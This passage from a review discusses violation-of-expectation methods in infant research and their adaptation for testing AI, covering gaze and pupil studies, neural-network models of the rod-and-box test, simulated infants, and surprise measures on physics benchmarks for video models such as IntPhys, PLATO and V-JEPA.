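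Paulus thinks better controls can't fix the problems. He argues that the method depends on too many questionable assumptions, that its findings are inconclusive, and that infant psychology should abandon it. Stahl and Kibbe replied by defending the method as an important tool. Abandoning it entirely seems excessive when a hint that explains the event can make an effect disappear. But Paulus's criticism applies fully to experiments that have only the two test events.

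### Pupils, gaze and play

If longer looking reflects a violated expectation, other behaviour should reflect it too. Pupils widen with attention and mental effort, and their size can be measured moment by moment. In 2012 Sirois and Jackson recorded the pupils of ten-month-olds in a version of the drawbridge test that varied both the rotation and the presence of the box. The results across all conditions, including changes in pupil size, were better explained by a response to the visible features of the events than by object permanence. Looking times to the usual pair of events alone could have been taken as evidence of object permanence. The study supports Bogartz and colleagues on the drawbridge test but does not bear on the rabbit experiment.

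Recording where infants look can reveal a response that total looking time does not. In a 2016 study, Yeung, Denison and Johnson showed infants of 8 to 11 months a coloured ball drawn from one of three containers. The infants looked at the whole scene for about as long whether or not the container held any balls of that colour, but when it held none, they spent more of that time looking at the ball and its container. This suggests that they had connected the outcome with its source, so equal total looking times do not show that infants missed the difference.

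Eye-tracking has also made it less clear what "expectation" means. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Daum and colleagues in which nine-month-olds watched an animated fish repeatedly swim behind a screen and approach the same one of two objects. After the objects changed places, the infants looked longer if the fish approached the other object, yet few had looked ahead to the correct object on the first test trial. In other experiments of this kind, infants did look ahead. Margoni and colleagues conclude that infants sometimes predict an outcome and sometimes only judge whether it makes sense after they have seen it.

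Infants also handle an object differently depending on which impossible event they saw. Stahl and Feigenson reported in 2015 that 11-month-olds who saw a toy apparently pass through a wall tended to bang it when given it to play with, while those who saw a toy float tended to drop it. General excitement would not explain why the action suited the violation. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) tested whether such behaviour reflects heightened arousal or a search for an explanation, and concluded that it reflects a search. Earlier work by the same pair found that infants with the strongest response to an object passing through an obstacle at 11 months also had the strongest response to a floating object at 17 months. The response at 17 months predicted parents' reports of how much their children wanted explanations at age three,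 but not how drawn the children were to new things.

*Amazed or Amused* (2026) reports that infants smile and laugh, rather than stare soberly, at some unusual but possible events that people act out for them, so their response may depend on the social setting.

### How reliable the effect is

The pooled analysis by Kunin and colleagues gives the best estimate of the effect's size. Across 76 experiments, infants looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an average difference of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37). The response to visual novelty was similar, at 0.24 standard deviations. The violation effect went in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 experiments. Two corrections for publication bias reduced the average violation effect to 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations.

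This effect is real but too small for experiments averaging 25 infants to detect reliably. By a rough calculation, an experiment of that size has less than a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that an infant's looking times to the two events are moderately correlated. One failure to replicate with a dozen infants, like the one in the top row of the table above, is therefore weak evidence, and a single success with a small group is not strong evidence either. Differences in procedure also make the results harder to interpret. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed 15 violation-of-expectation studies of how infants understand false beliefs, found that their experimental settings varied, and called for standard reporting.

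Kunin and colleagues also provide a partial test of the familiarity explanation. In some of the experiments they pooled, as in the drawbridge, the expected event looked less familiar than the unexpected one. In others, the two were equally familiar. A preference for familiar displays should have made the violation effect larger in the first kind, but they found no reliable difference. Bogartz and colleagues could answer that some infants preferred familiar displays and others preferred new ones, so the effects cancelled out. The pooled experiments also don't include the 1985 drawbridge experiment or its 1987 follow-up, so they support the method in general more than the claim about five-month-olds and hidden boxes.

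### A network that passes without the ability

Simple explanations of infant looking usually remain hypothetical, but Aubret and Triesch (2025) built some as computational models and tested them in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*. Mental rotation means imagining an object turning, step by step, from one view to another. In a common infant test, babies habituate to an object that turns through 240 degrees. They then see either the same object or its mirror image turn through the remaining 120 degrees. If they look longer at the mirror image, researchers infer that they mentally rotated the original.

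Aubret and Triesch trained a neural network on about 219,000 videos filmed while moving around everyday objects. It learned to give similar internal codes to views that occur close together in time, but it could not rotate anything step by step. They compared its codes for the habituation views and the test views, and counted the object with the single closest match as familiar. The network usually identified the original object when the gap between the two sets of views was 20 degrees or less, as it is in most published infant tests. Comparing raw pixels produced a similar pattern.

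With larger gaps, the network treated the mirror image as the more familiar object. Nine-month-olds tested with a 54-degree gap had looked longer at the original, and the researchers inferred that the infants had switched to preferring the familiar object. Aubret and Triesch suggest instead that the new views of the original looked newer to the infants than the mirror image did. If so, part of the long argument about familiarity and novelty depends on researchers' assumptions about which display infants find familiar.

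They also simulated a violation-of-expectation test in which an object turns under a cover and reappears facing the wrong way. A network that estimated the turn directly from the two views picked the correct outcome almost every time with everyday objects. It failed with abstract shapes made of joined cubes when they turned more than about 10 degrees.

Aubret and Triesch conclude that children under five may not need mental rotation to produce these results, though this does not rule out that they use it. They recommend testing children with the abstract shapes and with gaps above 20 degrees, where the simple strategies fail. Their explanation is weakened by the fact that the network succeeded on the habituation test only with the closest-match rule. The effect disappeared when they averaged over all the views, and they know of no independent evidence about which rule children follow. The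 network had also seen more objects than a young child would.

### What a machine test inherits

A researcher can copy the drawbridge experiment's screen, box and two rotations exactly for a video model. But the claim that infants pass because they know hidden objects persist comes from the disputed argument above. If a model has a larger prediction error for the impossible rotation, its result resembles the infants', and the same alternative explanations apply. The researcher therefore also needs to copy the control conditions. Moving the box out of the screen's path should remove the difference in prediction error. In the rabbit test, showing a second rabbit beforehand should also remove the difference, provided the model can carry information from one clip to the next.

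Infants' expectations are also sometimes wrong, which makes it harder to decide which answer a test should count as correct. Margoni and colleagues report that 7.5-month-olds look longer when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle, although this is physically possible, because they expect a box to need more support. A model that responded the same way would be wrong on a benchmark based on the laws of physics but right on one that measures resemblance to infants.

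The infant data also provide no scale for checking how large a model's surprise score, or prediction error, should be. Margoni and colleagues warn that looking twice as long at one violation as at another does not mean it is twice as surprising, and that the method in general gives only a yes-or-no answer.

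## Learning models and simulated infants given the rod-and-box test

An infant in the rod-and-box test forms some impression of what lies behind the box, then reveals it by looking longer at one of two rods. A machine version needs an equivalent of both steps. The most widely discussed computer model learns to judge whether the rod is one object, but it has no gaze. A later model moves its gaze around the display without learning. The simulated infant SEDRo, described earlier, could in principle both learn and direct its gaze, though its designers have published only a plan and a prototype of the test.

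### A network that learns but does not look

Mareschal and Johnson (2002), in *Learning to perceive object unity*, trained small neural networks on simple animations. Each animation has 14 frames, and each frame is a grid of 14 by 14 squares with a box of 4 by 4 squares in the middle. Either one long rod or two shorter pieces enter from one side, pass behind the box and leave on the other. The objects are in full view at the beginning and end, but in between, the box can hide the part that would show whether there is one object or two.

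Seven detectors, all built in, process each frame. They detect:

- movement anywhere in the frame
- movement both above and below the box
- movement in the same direction above and below the box
- visible parts that are parallel
- visible parts that would meet if they continued behind the box
- background dots appearing or disappearing
- parts that reach the edge of the box without a gap

The seven results pass through three intermediate units to two output units. One pattern of output means "one object", the opposite pattern means "two objects", and anything else counts as undecided.

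The networks learn which combinations of cues go with one object. While the objects are in full view, another built-in mechanism supplies the correct answer. When the box hides the middle, only a fading memory of that answer remains. The target that the network learns to match at time t is

T(t) = E(t) + 0.4 × T(t − 1)

where E is the answer from direct view, and is zero when the middle is hidden. The target therefore shrinks to 40% of its size after one hidden frame and to 16% after two. For a few frames the network receives the cues of a partly hidden rod together with a trace of the right answer, and training strengthens the connections between them.

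Mareschal and Johnson trained ten networks on eight animations, two with a single rod and six with two pieces that did not move together. They then tested the networks on frames in which the rod was visible only above and below the box. At first the networks classified a rod moving in front of a dotted background as two objects. This began to change after about 4,000 rounds of training, and by 8,000 rounds nine of the ten classified it as one. The networks were also correct on 14 of 18 animations outside the training set. Ten other networks, trained on only four animations, were correct on 15 of 22.

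The change from two objects to one follows the same order as in infants between birth and four months, but the model has no equivalent of looking. Mareschal and Johnson left out habituation and the preference for novelty because they could read the result directly from the network's output.

The networks resemble infants less closely in the details. Early in training they classified everything as two objects, which quickly reduced error because six of the eight training animations contained two objects. In a commentary published with the paper, Cohen and Chaput suspected that this choice of animations predetermined the answer, since infants probably see more whole rods than matching pairs of pieces. The networks also came to rely mainly on alignment, because only the single rods in their training set had parts that lined up. They classified a still rod as one object sooner than a moving one,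 whereas infants perceive a moving rod as complete months before a still one.

Background dots help four-month-olds but made the task harder for the networks. Mareschal and Johnson traced this to an accident. The dot detector switched on for one frame whenever an animation with a plain background followed one with dots, so it was on in about 51% of frames. Most animations showed two objects, so the detector became a weak sign of two objects. Munakata and Stedron, in another commentary, asked how anyone could know that the model's successes were not similar accidents. Mareschal and Johnson accept that the model can't predict which cues infants use, because infants see a much richer world.

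Other critics objected to how much was built into the model. Marcus estimated that experience changed only 18 of its roughly one thousand connections. Smith argued that the network "knows what unity is" from the start, because it receives the correct answer whenever the objects are in full view, along with all the relevant cues and no irrelevant ones. Mareschal and Johnson replied that the infant test similarly assumes newborns can tell one visible rod from two visible pieces, since their looking times would otherwise mean nothing. The network still has to learn how to answer when the middle is hidden.

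This reply seems right but limited. The model shows that a learner that can already tell one visible object from two and detect useful cues does not need a further innate rule about hidden parts. Mareschal and Johnson themselves call the model an existence proof. It is not evidence that infants learn this way, and it does not explain where the detectors come from.

Franz and Triesch (2010), in *A unified computational model of the development of object unity*, tried to explain a wider set of results with a single model. Like many current video models, their network learns by prediction, in this case of how objects will move as they pass behind one another. They apply it to objects that disappear completely as well as to the rod. Franz (2010), a doctoral dissertation on the same topic, also covers occluders of different sizes and the difference between still and moving objects, on which Mareschal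 and Johnson's networks did not match infants.

### A model that looks but does not learn

The gaze model builds on Amso and Johnson's finding, described earlier, that three-month-olds who saw the rod's visible parts as one object were also better at finding an odd bar among many identical ones. Schlesinger, Amso and Johnson (2007) asked in *The Neural Basis for Visual Selective Attention in Young Infants* what change in the brain might explain the difference in searching.

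Their program takes an image and produces eye movements in four steps:

1. It makes separate maps of brightness, colour, motion and the orientation of edges.
2. Within each map, active locations suppress others that have the same feature, so a tilted bar stands out among upright ones.
3. It adds the maps together into a single salience map, which gives each location a value for how much it stands out.
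4. It picks the next place to look at random from the 100 most active locations, favouring the more salient.

The program does not learn from experience. Schlesinger and colleagues set three features by hand to imitate growth: the randomness of the eye movements, the distance over which locations compete, and the number of rounds of competition. When they raised the number of rounds from three to four, the program found the tilted bar in 59% of trials instead of 47%. The infants who completed the rod had found it in 57% of trials and the others in 46%. The program also took longer to find the bar with four rounds, just as the infants who completed the rod had been slower than the others.

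*Simulating the role of visual selective attention* (Schlesinger, Amso and Johnson, 2012) tested the same program on the rod-and-box display, using a five-second animation of the rod moving behind the box, repeated 20 times for each simulated infant. The program's gaze cannot leave the display, so it has no looking time, cannot habituate and cannot show a preference between two test displays. The paper instead measures rod scans, which are eye movements that stay on one visible part of the rod or go from one part to the other. Rod scans had made up 19% of eye movements in the real infants who perceived the rod as one object and 13% in the others.

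Schlesinger and colleagues tried 110 combinations of the two kinds of competition, with ten simulated infants for each. As the number of rounds increased, the share of rod scans generally rose from the range seen in infants who did not complete the rod to the range seen in those who did. Increasing only the distance of competition did not have this effect. The researchers link the rounds of competition to sustained activity in the parietal cortex, a part of the brain involved in directing attention, and suggest that its development helps infants complete objects.

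The match with infants is loose. The 95% confidence interval for rod scans was 12% to 25% in the infants who completed the rod and 9% to 17% in the others, and many settings fall where the two ranges overlap. A second simulation used a narrower box, which helps two-month-olds complete the rod. With little competition, the program made more rod scans than with the standard box. But the narrower box also enlarged the area that counted as rod, so even an aimless gaze would have landed there more often.

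More importantly, the program never saw the complete and broken rods and has no way of representing one object or two, so it reproduces the eye movements that go with completion in infants but not completion itself. The two simulations show that a single change in attention could improve both searching and scanning. That fits Johnson's view that a general skill in directing the eyes comes first, but the evidence that better scanning leads to seeing one rod is still only the correlation in infants.

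### SEDRo and VECA

SEDRo's agent controls the horizontal angle, vertical angle and focal length of its eyes. It has a sharp 8-degree view and a blurred 100-degree view. At the distance Kellman and Spelke's infants sat from the rod, the sharp view would cover only about 13 cm of the 53 cm rod. The agent would have to move its eyes between the rod's two visible parts, or detect their common motion in the blurred view.

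The environment gives the agent no external reward. In an example from Pothula and colleagues, the environment supplies a number for the amount of food in the agent's stomach, and the agent itself has to judge whether that number is good or bad. The designers do build in a schedule of physical development. The agent has no vision before birth, is near-sighted for the first three months, and gains muscle strength over time.

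Pothula and colleagues provide a table of milestones for judging progress in vision, joint attention, movement, language and reasoning. Each is tied to a stage between the womb and 18 months, although the simulation ends at 12 months. Many entries contrast two ages. For instance, two-month-olds do not anticipate a regular sequence of pictures, but 3.5-month-olds look to the next position about a fifth of a second before the picture appears. A test in SEDRo would check whether the agent's behaviour changes in the same way.

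The prototype includes a moving rod and a separate data channel that records the agent's visual attention to it. A shorter paper, *An Open-World Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Islam, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), describes the rod-and-box test and proposes comparing agents' average gaze times with infants'. Neither paper reports results from a trained agent, and no such results appear to have been published since.

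A related environment does have such results, though for different tests. Park, Oh and Lee (2022), in *VECA*, gave a simulated toddler 81 tasks adapted from the Bayley Scales, a standard assessment of development in children up to 42 months. They trained one agent with rewards for success at the tasks and another with rewards based only on its own prediction errors, a method known as curiosity-driven learning. Both reached a total score typical of a five-month-old, but Park and colleagues describe the first agent as only marginally better than one acting at random. An agent can also match an infant's total score by succeeding at a very different mixture of tasks.

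Any gaze test needs a rule for what counts as looking. In VECA, the agent counts as looking at an object when its head points within about 18 degrees of it. That may be precise enough to tell whether a toddler has noticed a toy. In the rod-and-box test, however, the whole rod would fit within that margin, so the measure could not show which part of the rod the agent was looking at.

### New or familiar

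Islam and colleagues write that newborns lack perceptual completion and look longer at the complete rod because it is more like the rod they saw behind the box, and so more familiar. The usual interpretation is that newborns saw two pieces, so the complete rod is new to them.

If the complete rod looked familiar to newborns, they had presumably seen something like a complete rod behind the box, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of completion. The age trend could then reflect only a change in preference, with newborns preferring what is familiar, four-month-olds preferring what is new, and both seeing one rod.

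A 1990 experiment by Slater's team, which Mareschal and Johnson cite, supports the usual interpretation. Newborns habituated to a complete rod that moved in full view in front of the box, and then looked longer at the broken rod, which was the new display.

An agent's score depends on whether the researcher assumes that it looks longer at what is new or at what is familiar. If an agent spends 62% of its looking time on the complete rod, a researcher who assumes a preference for the new will conclude that it saw two pieces and failed, while one who assumes a preference for the familiar will conclude that it saw one rod and passed. SEDRo's table of milestones lists a reversal of novelty preference between 6 and 12 months, so one scoring rule for all ages could be wrong for some of them. It is safer to measure which preference an agent has with rods in full view before interpreting the test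 with the box.

### A protocol for comparing gaze times

Suppose a team trains 40 agents in SEDRo, each with different random starting values, and saves a copy of each at simulated ages of a few days, two months and four months. All numbers in this example are invented.

The team first defines a look as at least half a second during which the centre of the agent's gaze stays inside the display's outline. A trial ends once the gaze has been outside for two seconds in a row, or after 60 seconds. The room needs something else to look at, or the agent will have little reason to turn away. The two-second limit comes from infant research and may not suit an agent whose eyes move much faster or slower than a baby's, so the team should check that the results hold with other limits.

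Each agent then watches the rod move behind the box over repeated trials and keeps learning as it watches. The team can use the infant criterion and stop once looking time has fallen by half. The team reports agents that have not met this criterion after 20 trials as a separate group, because dropping them might leave only the agents that happened to behave like infants.

At test, each agent sees the complete rod and the broken rod in alternation, three times each. Half of the agents see the complete rod first. An advantage of simulation is that the team can restore a saved copy of an agent and run it through the other order and every control condition, with no memory of the earlier tests. But restored copies of one agent are not independent of each other, so the sample size remains 40 however often the team tests each agent.

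The measure is the share of looking time spent on the broken rod. An agent that looks at the broken rod for 12, 9 and 6 seconds and at the complete rod for 7, 6 and 5 seconds spends 27 of 45 seconds on the broken rod, or 60%. The team averages this share over the 40 agents. If the shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus about 5 points.

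The table shows invented averages for three types of agent. In the two control conditions, the agents habituate to a rod in front of the box, so none of it is hidden.

| Agent type and simulated age | Broken-rod share after rod behind box | After complete rod in full view | After broken rod in full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a few days | 38% | 63% | 36% |
| A, two months | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| A, four months | 62% | 65% | 35% |
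| B, four months | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| C, four months | 38% | 37% | 64% |

At every age, Type A looks longer at whichever rod is new when nothing is hidden. The change in its first column therefore probably reflects a shift from seeing two pieces behind the box to seeing one rod. Infants change in the same order between birth and four months.

Type B looks equally at the two rods even after seeing one of them in full view. Either it cannot tell them apart or its gaze does not respond to novelty, so its 50% in the first column is not evidence for or against completion. Type C has the same 38% as the youngest type A agents, but the controls show that it looks longer at what is familiar, so it probably saw one rod.

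A match at three ages is fairly weak evidence, since many processes could produce a steady rise. Testing the agents on variations of the display that change infants' responses would be stricter. Two-month-old agents should look longer at the broken rod when the box is lower, and four-month-old agents should have no preference after watching a still rod. The team should also include Kellman and Spelke's baseline condition, in which only the top of the rod moves.

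SEDRo's schedule of physical development also makes the results harder to interpret, because it sharpens the agent's vision after three months. An agent that begins to see the rod as one object at four months may have learned nothing relevant in between. The team can check this by giving some agents sharp vision from birth and by testing the youngest agents with the vision of a four-month-old agent. If the youngest agents pass as soon as their vision is sharp, the programmed schedule produced the age trend.

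### What drives an agent's gaze

Infants usually look longer at something new after habituation. A simulated infant has no such tendency unless its learning rule or reward gives it one. This is a particular problem in SEDRo, where the agent must supply all its own rewards.

Agents that represent the partly hidden rod as one object, and whose predictions therefore fit the complete rod better than the broken one, may still look at the two rods differently depending on what they are rewarded for. An agent rewarded for prediction errors, like VECA's curiosity-driven agent, should look longer at the broken rod. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions should look longer at the complete rod, and one rewarded only for food has no reason to look at either. Only the first would pass under the usual scoring, even though all three perceive the same thing.

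Even an agent rewarded for prediction error may not look at the displays as infants do. It might stare at a flickering screen that it can never learn to predict, and ignore both rods. Rewarding the agent for *reducing* prediction error avoids this, because the agent gains nothing from watching pure noise. But the agent might then learn to predict both test displays so quickly that its looking times hardly differ.

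Researchers can build an attraction to novelty into an agent and still use the test, because psychologists assume the same attraction in infants and the test is meant to show which rod the infant or agent treats as new. But the agent's tendency to look longer at new things then can't count as a result in itself. Researchers could also avoid relying on gaze, either by comparing prediction errors, as they do with video models, or by reading an answer from the network's output, as Mareschal and Johnson did. Mareschal and Johnson could do this only because they gave the network output units that already stood for one object and two objects.

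Several controls can help locate the cause of a failure. Showing the rods in full view, as in the table, tests discrimination and the direction of preference together. A simpler check is to habituate the agent to a ball and then show it a cube. If it doesn't look longer at the cube, the researcher should fix how the agent directs its gaze before testing anything about hidden objects. To compare learning methods, researchers could give every agent the same gaze rule, such as always looking where recent prediction error is largest. Differences between the agents would then be more likely to come from what they had learned about objects. Testing untrained agents with the same gaze rule would show how much of the result comes from the display itself, since motion and sharp edges may attract the gaze without any learning.

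An agent may also fail because it never looked at the useful parts of the display. The studies of infants' eye movements could not separate this from a failure to use what the infants saw, because the infants chose where to look. In a simulation, a researcher can move the agent's eyes back and forth between the two visible ends of the rod during habituation. If agents that normally fail then look longer at the broken rod, they had been failing because of where they looked. In a stricter test, the researcher records everything that a successful agent saw during habituation and feeds the same images to an unsuccessful one. If the second agent still shows no sign of completion, but passes the controls with rods in full view, the problem is probably in what it does with the images.

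## Video models: prediction error in place of looking time

For a video network, researchers replace looking time with a surprise score, and how they compute it affects which violations it can detect. Because the network has no gaze, they don't have to decide what should attract it.

### Three ways to compute surprise

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, borrowed a measure that Itti and Baldi had used to predict human gaze. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible states of a scene before and after a new frame arrives. If p(z) is the probability of state z before the frame and q(z) is its probability afterwards, then

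surprise = Σ q(z) × ln(q(z) / p(z))

added up over all the states. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the frame leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and a model assigns a 95% probability to the ball still being there. If the screen drops and the ball is there, the probability rises to, say, 99%, and the surprise is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05), or about 0.02. If the ball is gone, the probability falls to 1% and the surprise is about 2.9. Piloto and colleagues' network described a scene with 256 uncertain quantities instead of two states, but surprise is calculated in the same way. The measure only works for models that represent their own uncertainty in this form, and many video models do not.

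Pixel error needs nothing more than a predicted picture:

pixel error = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the actual brightness of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is the predicted brightness. As Piloto and colleagues point out, this measure penalises mistakes about large objects more than mistakes about small ones, which has little to do with physics. Imagine black squares on a white background. If a square 16 pixels wide appears one pixel to the right of its predicted position, 32 pixels are wrong. If a square four pixels wide vanishes altogether, only 16 are.

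The third measure is error in representation space. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, use it for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into a numerical code, and a predictor, which estimates the code of frames that it has not received. For a stretch of video starting at frame t, the surprise is

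S(t) = ‖predicted code of the later frames − actual code of those frames‖₁

where the bars mean that the absolute differences between the two codes are added up.

An encoder can leave out details that are nearly impossible to predict, such as how leaves move in the wind. But a violation that affects only omitted details cannot raise the score. In the worst case, known as collapse, the encoder gives every frame the same code, so the error is always zero. To guard against this, V-JEPA computes the actual code with a second encoder, whose settings are a slowly updated average of the first one's.

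### One matched pair in numbers

All three measures give a score for each moment. The researcher must combine these scores into one for the whole video, usually by taking the average or the maximum. The scores in the next table are invented. In the first two videos, a ball rolls behind a screen in a plain room, and the screen then drops. The third shows the possible event again, but in a room with patterned wallpaper and more objects.

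| Video | Scores at six moments | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain room, ball still there (possible) | 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.55, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.58 |
| Plain room, ball gone (impossible) | 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.570 | 0.60 |
| Busy room, ball still there (possible) | 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.605 | 0.62 |

In the plain room, the impossible video's average is higher than the possible video's by 0.010, so the model passes. But the possible video in the busy room has a higher average than both, so no single threshold could correctly label each of the three videos as possible or impossible.

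For object permanence, Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA's average surprise was 0.0078 higher for the impossible video of a pair than for the possible one. The scores of possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.0157, about twice that difference. Variation between scenes therefore hides the effect of the violation unless the researcher compares videos of the same scene.

Garrido and colleagues found that average prediction error works better for choosing within a pair of videos, and maximum prediction error works better for judging a video alone. The maximum depends only on the most surprising moment, so it is less affected by how complicated the rest of the scene is. Violation-of-expectation experiments with infants resemble the easier task, choosing within a pair, because researchers compare how an infant looks at two versions of the same event.

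### IntPhys: four videos made from the same frames

Even with matched pairs, a program can pass by using an irrelevant cue. If every impossible video ended with an empty floor, for example, the program could simply give high scores to empty floors. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark that rules this out with sets of four computer-generated videos. In the simplest version, a video begins with one or two objects on the floor. A screen rises to hide them, then drops to show one or two objects.

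| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with one object | Possible | Impossible |
| Begins with two objects | Impossible | Possible |

The two possible videos and the two impossible ones are made from the same two beginnings and two endings, identical to the pixel but combined differently. A program that scores each frame by itself and adds up the results therefore gives the possible videos the same total as the impossible ones. To do better than chance, a program has to connect the end of a video with its beginning.

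The benchmark has three blocks. One tests object permanence, another tests whether objects keep their shape, and the third tests continuity, the rule that objects do not jump from place to place. Each block has 18 scenarios, which vary the number of objects (one to three), how they move, and whether the violation is visible or hidden. A visible violation happens in plain view, so a program could detect it by comparing neighbouring frames. A hidden one happens behind a screen, so detecting it requires memory. In the hardest scenarios, an object changes and then changes back, so comparing the first and last frames does not reveal the violation.

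Riochet and colleagues score the results in two ways. The relative error is the share of sets in which the program gives the possible videos a lower total plausibility score than the impossible ones. The absolute error is the probability that a possible video drawn at random from the whole test gets a lower plausibility score than an impossible one drawn the same way. Guessing gives 50% on both.

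The researchers trained two kinds of network on 15,000 videos of possible events. The networks could not predict convincing movement in pixels, especially for small objects on a detailed background, so the researchers had them predict simplified images that mark each pixel as object, occluder or background. On object permanence, the better network had a relative error of 7% to 9% for visible violations, depending on how far ahead it predicted, and about 50% for hidden ones. It could detect an object vanishing in plain view, but it apparently retained no usable information about what was behind the screen.

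People also did worse when the violation was hidden. Riochet and colleagues paid 540 online workers a dollar each to rate 40 videos for plausibility, which took about seven minutes. The workers' absolute error on object permanence was 18% for visible violations and 30% for hidden ones. On continuity it was 28% and 47%, so they did little better than guessing when an object jumped while hidden. These figures come from a quick, dull task and probably underestimate what an attentive adult could do.

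Piloto and colleagues added controls to the *training* videos to make superficial cues harder to use. In one of their tests, based on the drawbridge experiment, a plank falls towards a block. It comes to rest on the block in the possible event and ends up flat on the floor in the impossible one. A network might score the impossible event as surprising simply because planks near blocks usually end up propped, so the training set included scenes in which the plank fell on an empty patch of floor while a block stood elsewhere. The test also included the reverse case, in which a plank falling on an empty floor ends up propped on a block that was not there before.

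With a separate copy trained for each of the five categories, the network had higher average surprise for impossible events than for possible ones in every category. A single network trained on all five failed only on containment, the rule that an object inside a container moves with it. The network's predictions can also be displayed as pictures. When a block vanished under the falling plank, the predicted frames still showed part of the block sticking out above the plank.

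These significance tests used 8,000 pairs, enough for even a tiny effect to be significant. To test generalisation, Piloto and colleagues added a third pillar to scenes in which a ball rolls behind two pillars. The separately trained network still had significantly higher surprise for the impossible version. But the reported test statistic (t = 5.11) implies an average difference of only about 0.06 standard deviations, so the network can hardly have been reliable on individual pairs. Later studies mostly report the percentage of pairs a model gets right, which is easier to interpret.

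### ADEPT and PLATO: models that start with objects

Two models tested whether it helps a machine to start with a conception of objects, as Spelke thinks infants do.

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presented ADEPT. A trained network picks out the objects in each frame and estimates their positions, speeds and rough shapes, treating an occluder as a thin slab and everything else as an ellipsoid. A built-in physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in video games, then calculates where each object should go next. ADEPT runs many slightly different versions of the scene at once, including any objects that are out of sight, and gives more weight to the versions that fit each new frame.

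ADEPT's surprise at each moment is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to what appeared. An event with a probability of 90% scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. The video's score is the highest score at any moment. The engine also allows a small chance that an object will vanish or change speed for no reason. Without this, an impossible event could leave ADEPT with no version of the scene that matched its input.

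Smith and colleagues trained the perception network on 1,000 videos of moving objects that never collided. They tested ADEPT on eight scenarios from infant research, including the drawbridge, with objects that had not appeared in training. ADEPT ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, while three networks without built-in objects scored between 47% and 63%. It was the only model to beat chance in every scenario. It did worst (68%) when a ball that should have stopped at a wall appeared on the other side. The ball was a short distance from where it should have been, and ADEPT sometimes treated the difference as an error in its estimate of position.

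ADEPT's designers supplied the physics, so its success doesn't show whether a machine could learn it. PLATO, which Piloto's group introduced in 2022, learns how objects behave, but researchers still give it masks that mark which pixels belong to each object in a frame and identify the same object from one frame to the next. One network compresses each object into a code of 16 numbers. A second network predicts the objects' codes in the next frame, using a separate memory for each object and taking account of how the objects affect one another.

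The training set was 300,000 short computer-generated videos of objects rolling, colliding, falling and dropping into containers. None of them showed the events used in the test. The designers measured surprise as pixel error, summed over all frames. They also improved on the IntPhys design by joining the halves of their test videos at a shared frame. Every pair of neighbouring frames therefore appears in both possible and impossible videos, so a model cannot pass by detecting sudden changes.

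The designers also built a comparison model that was as similar as possible, except that it compressed the whole scene into one code of 128 numbers. The table gives the share of test sets in which each model's surprise was higher for the impossible videos.

| Concept | Rule that the impossible video breaks | PLATO | Model with one code per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
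| Directional inertia | Objects do not change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through one another | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | Objects do not vanish or appear from nowhere | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects keep features such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

The comparison model did no better than chance on three of the concepts, and its scores on the other two varied widely between training runs. It had about four million more parameters than PLATO, so these results were not due to a lack of capacity.

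PLATO's designers then tested it, without further training, on three of ADEPT's scenarios. These contained rabbits, bowling pins and a screen that rotated upwards, all of which were new to PLATO. It was correct on 97% of the longer drawbridge videos, 79% of the shorter ones and about 77% of those with a ball and a wall. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than how its training videos looked.

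The masks are the main weakness of the result. An untrained PLATO with the same masks showed no effect, so the masks alone do not explain it. But they identified each object for PLATO when it came out from behind a screen, and the ability to do this unaided is much of what a test of object permanence is meant to measure. Riochet and colleagues had shuffled the object labels between frames in IntPhys for this reason.

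The advantage of object codes may also depend on the training data. PLATO's designers found a much smaller gap between the two kinds of model in earlier, informal experiments, where the training videos were more like the test videos. They suggest that object codes mainly help a model to generalise from limited examples.

### V-JEPA: learning from ordinary video

V-JEPA's developers trained it on ordinary videos, mostly tutorials on subjects such as cooking, without giving it object masks or any information that the world contains objects. They hid large blocks of each clip from the encoder, usually in the same part of the picture throughout, and trained the predictor to estimate the code of the hidden parts. This training did not require the model to predict the future. Garrido and colleagues then tested it by giving it the first part of a clip and comparing its predicted code for the rest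 with the actual code. They did not train it on any of the test videos.

The researchers tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks, IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel. IntPhys and GRASP are computer-generated. GRASP has about 4,000 videos and covers more rules than IntPhys. InfLevel, which Weihs and colleagues built with Baillargeon, has about 4,000 films of real objects. The largest version of V-JEPA correctly identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs (95% confidence interval 95% to 99%), 66% of GRASP pairs (64% to 68%) and 62% of InfLevel pairs (60% to 63%).

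To find out how much of this came from training, they ran the same tests on 20 untrained copies of the network with random settings. An untrained network can score above the 50% expected by chance if the impossible videos in a benchmark tend to contain, for instance, more movement than the possible ones. GRASP's designers meant its videos to be judged one at a time, and its pairs are not as well matched as those in IntPhys. The next table compares the untrained networks with five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA on the rules where training made a reliable difference.

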